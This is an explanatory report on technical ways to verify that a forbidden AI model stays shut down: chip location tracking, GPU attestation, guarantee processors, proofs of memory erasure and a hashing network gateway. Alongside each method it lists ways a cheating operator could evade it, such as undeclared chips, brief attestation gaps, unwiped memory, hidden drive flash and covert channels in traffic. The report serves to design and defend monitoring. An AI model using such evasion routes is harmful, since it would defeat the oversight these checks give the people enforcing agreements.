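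The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him in private technical discussions that they could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Still, Nvidia's release of Fleet Intelligence and the prototype on H100s make "infeasible" hard to defend as a description of checking which country a chip is in. "Untested" is fairer, at least where the operator is a government willing to take chips apart to defeat the check.

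Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* that the bill would require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031. An amendment Huizenga drafted in June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have Commerce consult outside experts on the mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days of the law taking effect.

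By November, negotiators were considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 8, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House's defense bill included the Act. The Act was not yet law, but the site cited Bloomberg as expecting Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

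### What a location shows about a stopped model

If a state has closed a data center and promised to leave the chips inside, location checks could provide evidence that it has done so, and they could cover every chip rather than a sample. But a chip can respond only while it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald make this point about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it also applies to a data center with its electricity off. The operator would have to switch the racks on for each check, perhaps one row at a time, with a meter to show that they did nothing more than respond.

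The verifier would also need to locate chips much more precisely than to within 20 miles, since the operator might have another data center in the same city. A landmark server inside the closed building would help, because the signal would no longer cross the public internet. But to place a chip within 1 km, the verifier could tolerate only about 7 microseconds of uncertainty in the whole exchange, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply. Seals and cameras would be simpler if the state allowed them.

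Avellar and Grunewald suggest another test for chips without power, which is to recall a random sample. The verifier picks serial numbers, and the operator has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. If the operator had secretly moved 2 percent of a large site's chips abroad, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The short deadline makes it harder to bring back a chip from far away, but it would not expose one moved only across town. Embassy staff would also have to check for decoys, and a fingerprint could help.

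If the data center stays open, the location of its chips is almost no evidence of whether the model has stopped running. A GPU would send the landmark server the same reply whether it was running the forbidden model or a permitted one. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a customer on another continent could be renting it to run the model. It doesn't show whether the weights are still on a drive in the building, either.

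Location checks are more useful against a restart of the model at another site. If a chip from the closed site stops responding, the verifier has a reason to ask to see it. But if the chip has been moved to an undeclared data center, the missing response would not reveal where it went. An operator could also leave every known chip in place and run the model on others that the verifier had never registered.

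Many of those other chips would fall outside the American system. Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's hardware. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips exported from the United States or moved within or between foreign countries, so it would not help a foreign government check a data center in the United States. The Act also would not cover AI chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make and install in China, so a developer there could move a model to those chips without moving any tracked Nvidia GPUs.

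## Remote attestation on Nvidia's confidential-computing chips

A location check gives the same result whichever model a GPU is running, so at a working data center the verifier also needs evidence about software. Remote attestation supplies some of it. On request, the chip sends a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. Nvidia introduced this on its Hopper GPUs as part of confidential computing, a set of features that let customers process secret data on machines whose owners they don't trust. Cloud companies, including Alibaba Cloud in China, already sell confidential computing.

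Nvidia did not design these features for foreign verifiers. A cloud customer turns on confidential computing to protect its data from the operator. A state that wants to hide a model would rather leave confidential computing off, and the state or its companies own the machine.

### From a built-in key to a signed report

Nvidia publishes little about how the system works inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together for the H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents. They describe roughly this sequence:

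1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU, where only a security processor inside the chip can read it. A certificate from Nvidia confirms that the key belongs to a genuine GPU.
2. At start-up, the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, before running it. The GPU also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. From its built-in secret and some of these measurements, it derives the key that will sign its reports.
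3. As in a location check, the verifier sends an unpredictable number. The GPU has to include it in its report.
4. The GPU returns the signed report, which contains 64 records. Each holds the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia's own. It asks Nvidia whether any of them has been revoked, then compares the hashes with the expected values that Nvidia publishes.

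The GPU can do this only with an Intel or AMD CPU that has similar protections. The CPU runs the customer's software in a sealed virtual machine and produces its own attestation.

If every check passes, the verifier knows that it is dealing with a real Nvidia GPU whose firmware, driver and security settings are as expected. It does not yet know anything about the AI model. (Hopper chips can produce these reports in confidential-computing mode, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service does not collect signed reports from them.)

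### Adding the model to the report

The software that loads the model could fill this gap by hashing the weights before sending them to the GPU, then signing the hash with a key that the attested hardware had endorsed. The verifier would compare the hash with a list of the hashes of approved models. At an illustrative 10 gigabytes per second, hashing a one-terabyte model would take less than two minutes.

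*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are building a similar system to record how a developer trained a model. The hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data the machine loads later.

The software that loads the model needs as much scrutiny as the weights. An attestation that a machine runs an ordinary operating system would be almost worthless, because that system could load an approved model, report it, and then load another. The approved software would have to block or record every later change. Both states could read its source code beforehand, then use the hash in the attestation report to check whether the machine had loaded the version they read.

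A list of banned models would not work, because changing one weight in a trillion gives the file a new hash and leaves the model practically the same. If the verifier instead accepts only approved models, it will reject the altered copy. But the operator could still submit the banned model for approval under another name. Someone therefore has to examine each candidate, and do so again whenever a developer updates a permitted model.

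Confidential computing could help with that examination too. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could run tests on a model inside the protected environment and learn only whether it passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking that the tested weights and code match those in deployment, so that an operator can't substitute a harmless model. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. Recognizing a deliberately disguised model is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem.

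Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a system in which a machine receives the key to an encrypted model only after its CPU and GPU have passed the checks. A verifier could also ask for this arrangement and have the key to the banned model withheld, but that would stop the model only if nobody had kept an unencrypted copy.

### Why 9,950 good reports are not enough

If 9,950 of a data center's 10,000 GPUs send valid reports listing approved models, the verifier still has learned nothing about what the other 50 are doing.

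Fifty chips are half a percent of the site, but they could hold three copies of a one-terabyte model, with each copy on two eight-GPU H100 servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a Hopper GPU can generate about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that rate, 50 chips would produce more than 8 billion tokens a day.

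Baker and colleagues distinguish between authentic records and comprehensive ones. A signature makes a record hard to forge, but the operator can still delete the record or never create it. To conclude that the banned model is not running at the site, the verifier must know about every chip there, and each chip must attest to an approved model at all times.

If 50 of a data center's 10,000 chips send no attestation reports and those chips are on the verifier's list, the verifier can see that 50 reports are missing and send someone to look. If the operator never declared those chips, the verifier expects 9,950 reports and receives 9,950, all with valid signatures. Only a separate inventory of chips could expose the omission.

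Short periods when chips go unobserved can hide as much computing as undeclared chips. Fifty chips running all day provide 1,200 chip-hours. An operator could get the same amount from a fully declared site of 10,000 chips if each went unobserved for about seven minutes a day. This would not be difficult on current hardware, because confidential computing is a setting that takes effect after a reset. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone who controls the host machine can change this setting.

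Random challenges would close most of that gap. The verifier could challenge each chip about once an hour at unpredictable times and require a reply before the chip could be reset. A chip that was unavailable for seven minutes would have roughly an 11 percent chance of missing a challenge. If all 10,000 chips were unavailable for that long once a day, more than 1,000 would miss a challenge on the first day. Using chips that the verifier didn't know about would be a better way to cheat.

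Baker and colleagues' more thorough remedy combines start-up protection that the operator cannot switch off with software that issues a certificate for every job. This could make the record complete for each chip that has both. It would not cover undeclared chips or show whether a copy of the weights remained on a drive in the building.

### Why a rival state would not rely on the reports

Every step of the check depends on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, publishes the expected values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. Even when Intel's attestation service checks the CPU, Nvidia's service checks the GPU. Alibaba Cloud's customers also compare their chips with Nvidia's reference values.

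That might satisfy a bank renting GPUs, but not the Chinese government checking on an American data center, which would have to rely on an American company to vouch for American chips. Under pressure from Washington, Nvidia could certify a key that did not belong to a real chip, or sign firmware that reported false measurements. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own. The United States would have the same problem if it had to rely on attestations from Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips.

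An American verifier checking Nvidia chips in China would have less reason to distrust the manufacturer. But the prover would physically hold the chips, and would worry about what their American firmware might reveal.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might be able to transfer its authority to approve firmware to a verifier chosen by both sides. This would reduce the manufacturer's control over software but would not show what was in the silicon. Outsiders can see little of the chip's inner workings. Gu, Valdez and colleagues read the roughly four million addresses that a host computer can use to reach an H100's control registers. In confidential-computing mode, more than 99 percent returned zeros and 1,042 returned some other value. Nvidia has not published a description of what each register does.

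Inspecting the inside of a chip may not show whether it has been tampered with either. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacturing by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuitry or changing the layout. According to Cankaya, such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the defenses against tampering in chip design and production and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks by neutral third parties, with the strictest reserved for the most important chips.

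Similar security features also have a discouraging record. Petrie and Aarne note that people with physical access to a device can sometimes defeat the checks at start-up. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets got past the protections of leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies. Security has improved somewhat, and a fully updated iPhone is much harder to hack than it was ten years ago. But Nvidia's security model does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, which are also a weakness of location checks.

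Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### The precedent of warhead inspections

Nuclear arms control ran into the same problem decades ago. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, and the host wants to keep its design secret. A device that measures the object's radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail" could satisfy both, but Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* why this has been difficult. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that fakes a pass. After almost thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a device that met both conditions. Cankaya quotes a review from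 this field that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Some researchers responded by avoiding modern electronics. Kütt and Glaser built a detector around an Apple IIe, a computer whose processor has only about 4,200 transistors and dates from a time when nobody would have thought of sabotaging it for warhead inspections. The detector could tell similar radiation sources apart in two to three minutes. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed protecting the secret measurements without any electronics or software.

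Neither solution works for an AI chip, because it needs billions of transistors. But the precedent sets a very high standard. A verifier that only wants to deter cheating does not need proof that a chip has no flaws. If an attack requires hours of work on each GPU and leaves traces, random inspections could make it too risky. A back door in the chip's design is much more worrying, because it could affect every chip at once.

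### Guarantee processors and sealed enclosures

One response is to move the checking off the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which each GPU sits in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor all data and instructions entering or leaving the GPU, and could report on them or block work that broke an agreed rule.

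A small guarantee processor does not have to be fast or contain trade secrets, so its designers could publish the plans. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing those plans with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and checking that their results agree. Two rival states could each supply one. In the version they consider most robust, all of the GPU's traffic must pass through the guarantee processor, so the verifier no longer has to rely on the GPU's reports about itself.

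The enclosure protects both chips from tampering and comes in two kinds. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors can visit. If an operator had opened 50 of 10,000 enclosures, inspectors who examined about 600 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the GPU when someone breaks in. An agreement would need the tamper-responsive kind if it had to keep working after a state openly expelled the inspectors, as North Korea did.

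FlexHEG could also deal with some of the undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues discuss GPUs that slow down unless they regularly receive a new license, which the verifier grants only after seeing acceptable records. Fifty hidden chips would then soon become useless, wherever they were. However, one state could cripple another's computing by refusing licenses. As a compromise, the prover's own chips could issue the licenses while the verifier watched, so that the verifier would learn about every license but could not veto any. None of this would affect older GPUs built without the license requirement.

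Most of this hardware does not exist yet. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that a manufacturer would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to build the system into new chips and have them replace the old ones in frontier AI development. If Nvidia started in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing servers would be quicker. The network card is a promising candidate, because traffic between servers already passes through it and data center owners can replace it. An existing prototype measures a chip's power use but is far from the full design.

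Tamper-responsive enclosures are more established, but mainly for small security processors. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Engineers would have to adapt the enclosures to GPUs, which are larger and give off far more heat.

Ordinary confidential computing has advanced faster. The H100 system that Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested could protect only one GPU at a time. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 protects a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), Nvidia's partners were due to start selling it in the second half of 2026. Protecting a full rack removes a practical obstacle to attesting large models, which need many GPUs working together, but Nvidia still issues the certificates.

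Petrie and Aarne suggest using attestation in the meantime, backed by tamper-evident seals, separate sensors and intelligence agencies looking for attempts to get around it. Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building AI chips that two rivals can both trust, and work instead on systems in which each state relies only on its own processors.

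## Amodo Design's tests of verified memory wiping

In memory wiping, the prover overwrites everything its machines hold, then answers questions it could get right only if it had done so. The verifier doesn't have to trust what a chip reports about itself, as it would with attestation. Nor does anyone have to recognize the forbidden model, because the wipe destroys renamed, altered or encrypted copies along with everything else. The verifier learns nothing about what was there before.

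A wipe would also help verify that no usable copy of the weights remains at the declared site. Seals, location checks and attestation do not establish this.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering company with offices in Sheffield and London, has begun testing verified memory wiping for AI servers. Its first results, from 2026, are in samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a post on the company's blog. The company is also hiring for a range of roles in this field, according to its job advertisement *AI Verification*.

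### How a machine proves that its memory is full

Researchers call the method a proof of secure erasure. It relies on the fact that a machine has only so much memory. If the prover fills all of it with data that nobody could have predicted, there is no room for a model. The check has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the prover random data, or a short random seed from which to calculate the data. The prover writes the result to every memory location.
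2. The verifier asks for the contents of locations chosen at random.
3. The prover must answer before a deadline. It should have time to read the value from memory, but not to recompute it or fetch it from another device.

Random data can't be compressed, so a prover that keeps a one-terabyte model has to discard a terabyte of the fill. On a server with 2 TB of memory, that is half the fill, and the prover has less than one chance in a thousand of answering ten challenges correctly. Hiding the model in a whole rack is easier. samdorey puts the amount to be filled in a rack at 500 TB, and one terabyte is only 0.2 percent of that. About 1,500 challenges would still give the verifier a 95 percent chance of detecting the missing data, and would take 1.5 seconds at a millisecond each.

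The method comes from work on cheap connected devices such as sensors, whose owners want to remove malware without opening each one. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces it to a 2010 design by Perito and Tsudik. In that design, the verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device computes a keyed hash of it all. The last bits to arrive serve as the key, so the device can't start hashing until it has received everything.

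Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven such protocols on three small processors. All seven were feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory. A rack with 500 terabytes has about a billion times more, so these results are weak evidence of how long it would take to wipe a data center's memory.

### Sending the data or generating it

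The verifier could send all the random data over the network, but samdorey calculates that a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take two to three hours to deliver 500 TB. Amodo chose instead to send a seed and have the machine generate the data itself, which avoids the long transfer but requires a lot of computation.

Sending the data has an important advantage between rival states, because a prover can't recompute truly random numbers, however fast its chips are. If the machine generates the data instead, the verifier has to know how quickly a cheater could regenerate it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that sending the data is secure whatever the prover's computing power.

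Sending the data may also be faster if the drives are left out. For example, a server with 2 TB of working memory and its own 400-gigabit link could receive enough data to fill that memory in 40 seconds. The verifier would need to install a lot of equipment in someone else's data center to supply every server at that rate. Cankaya expects either approach to take tens of minutes to fill the working memory of a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips.

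### The chain of hashes

The simplest way to generate data from a seed would be to hash the seed with the number of each memory location. That would be useless as a proof, because a cheater could discard every value and recompute any of them with a single hash. Bursuc and colleagues make each value depend on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the value, or label, numbered *n*, H is the hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier labels used to compute L(n), and ‖ means joining the data end to end. To compute a label, the machine must first have computed every label it depends on. Labels near the start are easy to recompute, so the machine uses them only to compute later labels and then overwrites them. It keeps the labels at the end of long chains.

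A cheater might try to keep a few well-placed labels as shortcuts. The pattern of links has to prevent this, which is what Bursuc and colleagues mean by "depth-robust." Suppose the prover should store 1,000 labels but stores any 900 values from the whole calculation. At least 100 of the labels that the verifier may request must then still lie at the end of an unbroken chain of at least γ hashes. The cheater can recompute one of those in time only if it can perform that many hashes before the deadline. If *q* is the number it can perform, the condition for security is:

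q < γ

When this holds, a cheater's chance of passing one challenge is roughly the share of the labels it has kept, and each further challenge multiplies that chance by the same share. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, 6 kilobytes of malware hide on a device with 100 kilobytes of memory. This leaves room for 94 percent of the labels, so 112 challenges reduce the malware's chance of passing them all to one in a thousand (0.94¹¹²). They prove the simplest form of this bound for cheaters who never guess, and a slightly looser one for those who do.

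The machine must also be able to compute the pattern almost entirely within the space it is filling, because the wipe doesn't cover any extra working memory. Some earlier designs were much less thorough, and one of them could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of a device's memory. On a server with 2 TB, that would leave more than enough room for a one-terabyte model.

### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

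Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. Ordinary operating systems stop a program from taking over all the memory. They give it virtual addresses, move its data to disk when space runs short, and may shut it down. The engineers therefore built a minimal version of Linux, without even a display driver, and put the wiping program in its core. The program filled more than 1,900 MB of the Pi's 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The machine crashed when the program overwrote something the system needed.

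The company then measured hashing speeds on a server with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs. For 130 GiB of memory and labels of 32 bytes, samdorey gives this calculation:

- The memory holds about 4.4 billion labels.
- With the scaffolding, the machine has to compute 9.1 trillion, or about 2,084 for every label it keeps.
- At 40.9 million hashes per second, that takes a little over 61 hours.

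Most of that work is unnecessary. In this construction, the minimum chain length γ equals the number of labels kept, so one pattern covering the whole memory produces chains billions of hashes long. The chains only need to be too long for a cheater to recompute before the deadline. With a one-millisecond deadline, a cheater working at 40.9 million hashes per second can compute 40,900 hashes. The next power of two is 65,536, so the engineers could divide the memory into chunks of 65,536 labels (2 MiB each) and give each chunk its own pattern.

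The scaffolding for each label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of labels in the pattern. Using patterns of 2¹⁶ labels instead of about 2³² therefore cuts the work to about a quarter, or some 15 hours at the same speed. Separate chunks can also be filled at the same time, so 32 processor threads, if each worked at that speed, would finish in about half an hour while the GPUs filled their own memory.

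samdorey scaled the measured times up to a compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, one of the servers in a GB200 rack, and got 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes. This is an estimate for a machine that Amodo had not wiped. It leaves out the drives, and it doesn't include the challenges, whose duration the company had yet to calculate. The post is also a corrected version. Amodo's original results left out part of the requirement to keep only labels that are hard to recompute, a mistake that probably made wiping look faster than it is.

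The security margin is small if the prover is a state. A chain of 65,536 hashes is only 1.6 times as long as the chain the tested processor could compute in a millisecond. Each hash depends on the one before, so a cheater couldn't speed up the chain by adding processors, but could by using a faster one. A state could probably design a chip that computes this hash more than 1.6 times as fast. Amodo uses different hash functions for the two kinds of memory, partly so that a GPU can't help recompute the main processor's labels, but this doesn't protect against a chip built for the purpose.

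A shorter deadline would help much more. If the verifier allowed 10 microseconds instead of a millisecond, the tested processor could compute only 409 hashes, and a cheater would need a processor 160 times as fast. samdorey considers a millisecond a safe overestimate of the time an honest reply takes, since reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast data center switches add only microseconds.

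### The drives

Wiping a solid-state drive took far longer than wiping memory. Amodo tested a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, which should have filled it in about four minutes. After roughly 12 GiB, the speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB per second, because such drives have a small fast area for recent data and the rest is slower. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes.

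At that pace, 15 TB would take about 24 hours, and samdorey warns that a GB200 system with that much storage could take longer. This estimate assumes a single drive and data written in sequence. If the 15 TB were split across fifteen such drives and the machine could write to all of them at once, filling them would take about an hour and a half, but Amodo had not yet tested this.

A closed data center could spare 24 hours for a wipe, but a working one that wiped its memory every week would lose about 14 percent of its time, compared with 0.4 percent if each wipe took 43 minutes.

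Solid-state drives pose another problem besides slow writing. They contain spare flash, which the drive's controller uses to replace worn-out cells and the computer can't normally reach. Old data may survive there after the computer has overwritten every address it can access. If the spare flash came to 7 percent of 15 TB (an illustrative figure), it would hold about a terabyte, enough for the whole model. A prover that could rewrite the controller's software might hide a copy there. Cankaya's open questions include what a cheater could do with such leftover capacity.

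Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish proofs of erasure from permanent data destruction, which must prevent even a forensic laboratory from recovering the data. Proofs of erasure don't aim for that, because malware is harmless once a device can no longer run it. Recovery would matter a great deal for a model's weights, since anyone who recovered them could run the model on another machine.

The simplest option is to have no drives in the servers. At a closed site, inspectors could watch workers remove and shred the drives. At a working site, the operator could keep approved models on separate storage and load them over the network after each wipe. Amodo wants to study data center designs that would allow this.

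### How much unwiped memory is too much?

Even without drives, a machine can't wipe all of its memory, because it has to keep the wiping program, the operating system and the GPU drivers there. Amodo aims to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped by using a minimal version of Linux, but it still has to fit the GPU drivers into that version.

One GiB can hold about a thousandth of a one-terabyte model. Storing each weight in half a byte would shrink the model to 500 GB, which is still hundreds of times too large to fit. A prover that saved only 1 GiB of the weights could not run the model, so on a single machine that 1 GiB hardly matters.

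Unwiped memory matters more across a whole site. A site with 10,000 chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, and leaving 1 GiB unwiped in each adds up to 1.3 TB. A prover could split the model into 1,250 pieces, hide one in each server and reassemble them afterwards. This is harder than it sounds because much of the unwiped space would have to hold working software. Even so, the verifier should set its limit for the whole site rather than for each machine. To keep the total below 1 percent of the model, each server could leave only 8 MB unwiped. The Raspberry Pi left up to 100 MB unwiped, even though it had no GPU drivers to keep in memory.

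### Help from the next rack

The prover could also move the model during the wipe. If it wipes one drive and then another, it can copy the weights to the second while the verifier checks the first, and then copy them back. It can do the same between servers. samdorey therefore concludes that all memory and drives must be full at the same time. On a single machine, the prover can fill them all before the first challenge, and the verifier can then challenge them in an unpredictable order. A data center would have to do this across every connected server. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

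A neighboring machine could also store part of the fill and supply the missing answers. Early protocols ruled this out by assuming that the device had no outside contact during the test, which might require jamming its signals or enclosing it in a metal cage. Bursuc and colleagues need only assume that any helper is too far away to answer in time. That is reasonable for a sensor whose helper is across town, but in a data center the helper may be in the next rack. Allowing a millisecond is cautious when calculating how many hashes a cheater could perform, but a one-millisecond deadline would give any server in the building time to help.

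According to Cankaya, a server reads its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1 to 2 microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, the difference should be about ten times the timing noise. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier systems put the timing device right beside the memory.

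One of those systems, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023), worked on an AI chip, the Nvidia A100 GPU. The GPU computed a timed checksum of its own program while using all its processing units, so that any extra work would cause a noticeable delay. The verifier was a protected program on the same server's Intel processor. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to protect a GPU's user from remote hackers, so they trusted the hardware and its firmware and assumed that the verifier knew the exact configuration. A rival state could not make those assumptions, because the prover owns the machine and could replace any part of it.

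Until inspectors can use timing to tell neighboring servers apart, they could unplug the network cables. They could then clear a building in stages, provided that no wiped server was reconnected to an unwiped one. Otherwise the model could be moved to servers they had already checked.

### What a successful wipe would prove

If the verifier knows how much memory each machine has, and the machines get no outside help in producing their answers, a successful wipe is strong evidence that no usable copy of the model remained on them at that moment. It also shows that the model was not running on them, since running it would have required the same memory.

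The verifier can't rely on the prover to state a machine's storage capacity, because a server with an undeclared drive behind a panel would pass every challenge while still holding the model. Inspectors would have to open a random sample of servers, as they would when sealing a closed site, and confirm that the machine in front of them was the one answering the challenges.

Inspectors at a closed site may do just as well without a proof of erasure if they can cut the power, wait and watch the drives being shredded. The working memory of GPUs and processors loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The proof is more useful where the servers must be used again, or where the verifier can't be sure that every part has lost power.

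Timed challenges might also help between wipes. Cankaya suggests asking a server for random pieces of the data it is supposed to hold, such as the weights of an approved model. Correct and prompt answers would show that the approved model was in memory. They would rule out anything else being there only if the approved model and other known data filled all the space.

A wipe doesn't affect backups at other sites, so the operator could reload the model from one. Over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, a one-terabyte model could be back in memory in 20 seconds. If the verifier required a wipe every Monday, the model could run for the rest of the week unless something on the network blocked the weights from being sent back in.

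## A proposed gateway that records all data center traffic

A memory wipe shows what a machine held at one moment. To know what happens between wipes, the verifier needs a record of what enters and leaves the machines. A network tap can supply this record by copying or fingerprinting the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are ordinary commercial products. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange has used 60 tapping devices to capture and timestamp its traffic in Frankfurt, and about 100 American service providers use a tap-based probe for lawful wiretaps.

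Those taps work because a regulator or a court has authority over everyone involved, which is not true of two rival states. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device for rival states and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The operator would keep the site running but close it off so that all data entering or leaving must pass through the device. The device would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The operator would store the traffic itself, and the verifier could later pick any hash and demand the data that produced it.

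### One request through the gateway

Suppose a customer asks a permitted model to translate a letter:

1. The request arrives encrypted. The operator's own equipment decrypts it at the edge of the site, as many operators do already, and passes it to the gateway.
2. The gateway replaces some technical details of the connection, hashes the content and forwards the request to a server.
3. The model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token travels back to the gateway in its own small message, with about 200 bytes of packaging.
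4. The gateway hashes the answer in groups of network packets and sends the hashes to the verifier over a dedicated fiber. The prover receives an identical copy, and both sides note when each hash arrives.
5. The prover stores the request and the answer, along with a list of which hashes cover them.

The gateway doesn't have to detect where one answer ends and the next begins. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The prover has to keep track of which tokens fall under each hash, because it may have to rebuild exactly the 150 packets that a hash covers.

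A month later, the verifier picks that hash. The prover enters the matching data into a sealed auditing facility, which hashes it again and compares the two hashes. In Cankaya's design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the facility is inside the prover's own data center, so confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. A prover that can't produce the data, or produces data with a different hash, fails the check.

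Researchers call such a hash a commitment, because once the verifier has it, the prover can't alter the stored letter unnoticed. A match shows that the stored record is what passed over the network. The facility would have to repeat the computation to establish which model wrote the translation.

A verifier could recover very short messages from their hashes. A model's vocabulary is typically about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible one-token message in advance and look up the answers in a table. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialized chip could recover any meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message. Hashing 100 packets together would also solve the problem.

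### How two rivals can rely on one device

Neither state can prove to the other that a chip has no back door. The design by Cankaya and colleagues therefore has each state supply its own processors and check the output of the other's.

The checking depends on passive optical splitters. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibers so that light entering one divides between both. A splitter has no electronics or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making splitters easy to replace, so that either side could take one to a laboratory at short notice.

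The verifier's processor calculates the hashes, and the prover may fear that the processor will also send out customer data. A splitter on the outgoing fiber therefore lets the prover see everything the verifier receives. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If its hashes differ from the ones the verifier receives, the verifier's processor is either faulty or leaking data.

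The light signal could still carry a message while leaving the hashes correct. To prevent this, a device belonging to the prover reads the hashes and resends them as a new signal on its own schedule. Because this device could alter the hashes, another splitter returns the new signal to the verifier's processor, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

The gateway also needs random numbers for its network connections, because predictable ones would make the connections easier to hijack. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send a message, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit. If one side picks 0110 and the other 1010, the result is 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can control the result, because neither knows the other's number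 when it commits. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so generating them doesn't slow the traffic.

Cankaya lists the alarm that signals a disagreement between the processors as an open problem, because a state could block it to hide a violation or fake it to cause a false dispute. A malicious device could also leak one bit of information each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

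### Removing room for hidden messages

A prover running a forbidden model might try to send its results out hidden in legitimate traffic. The gateway makes this harder by overwriting the connection details that the prover could otherwise choose and by releasing packets on a fixed schedule. Researchers call a device that does this an active warden. Wardens that work at 100 gigabits per second already exist, but their designs rely on one trusted party owning the device.

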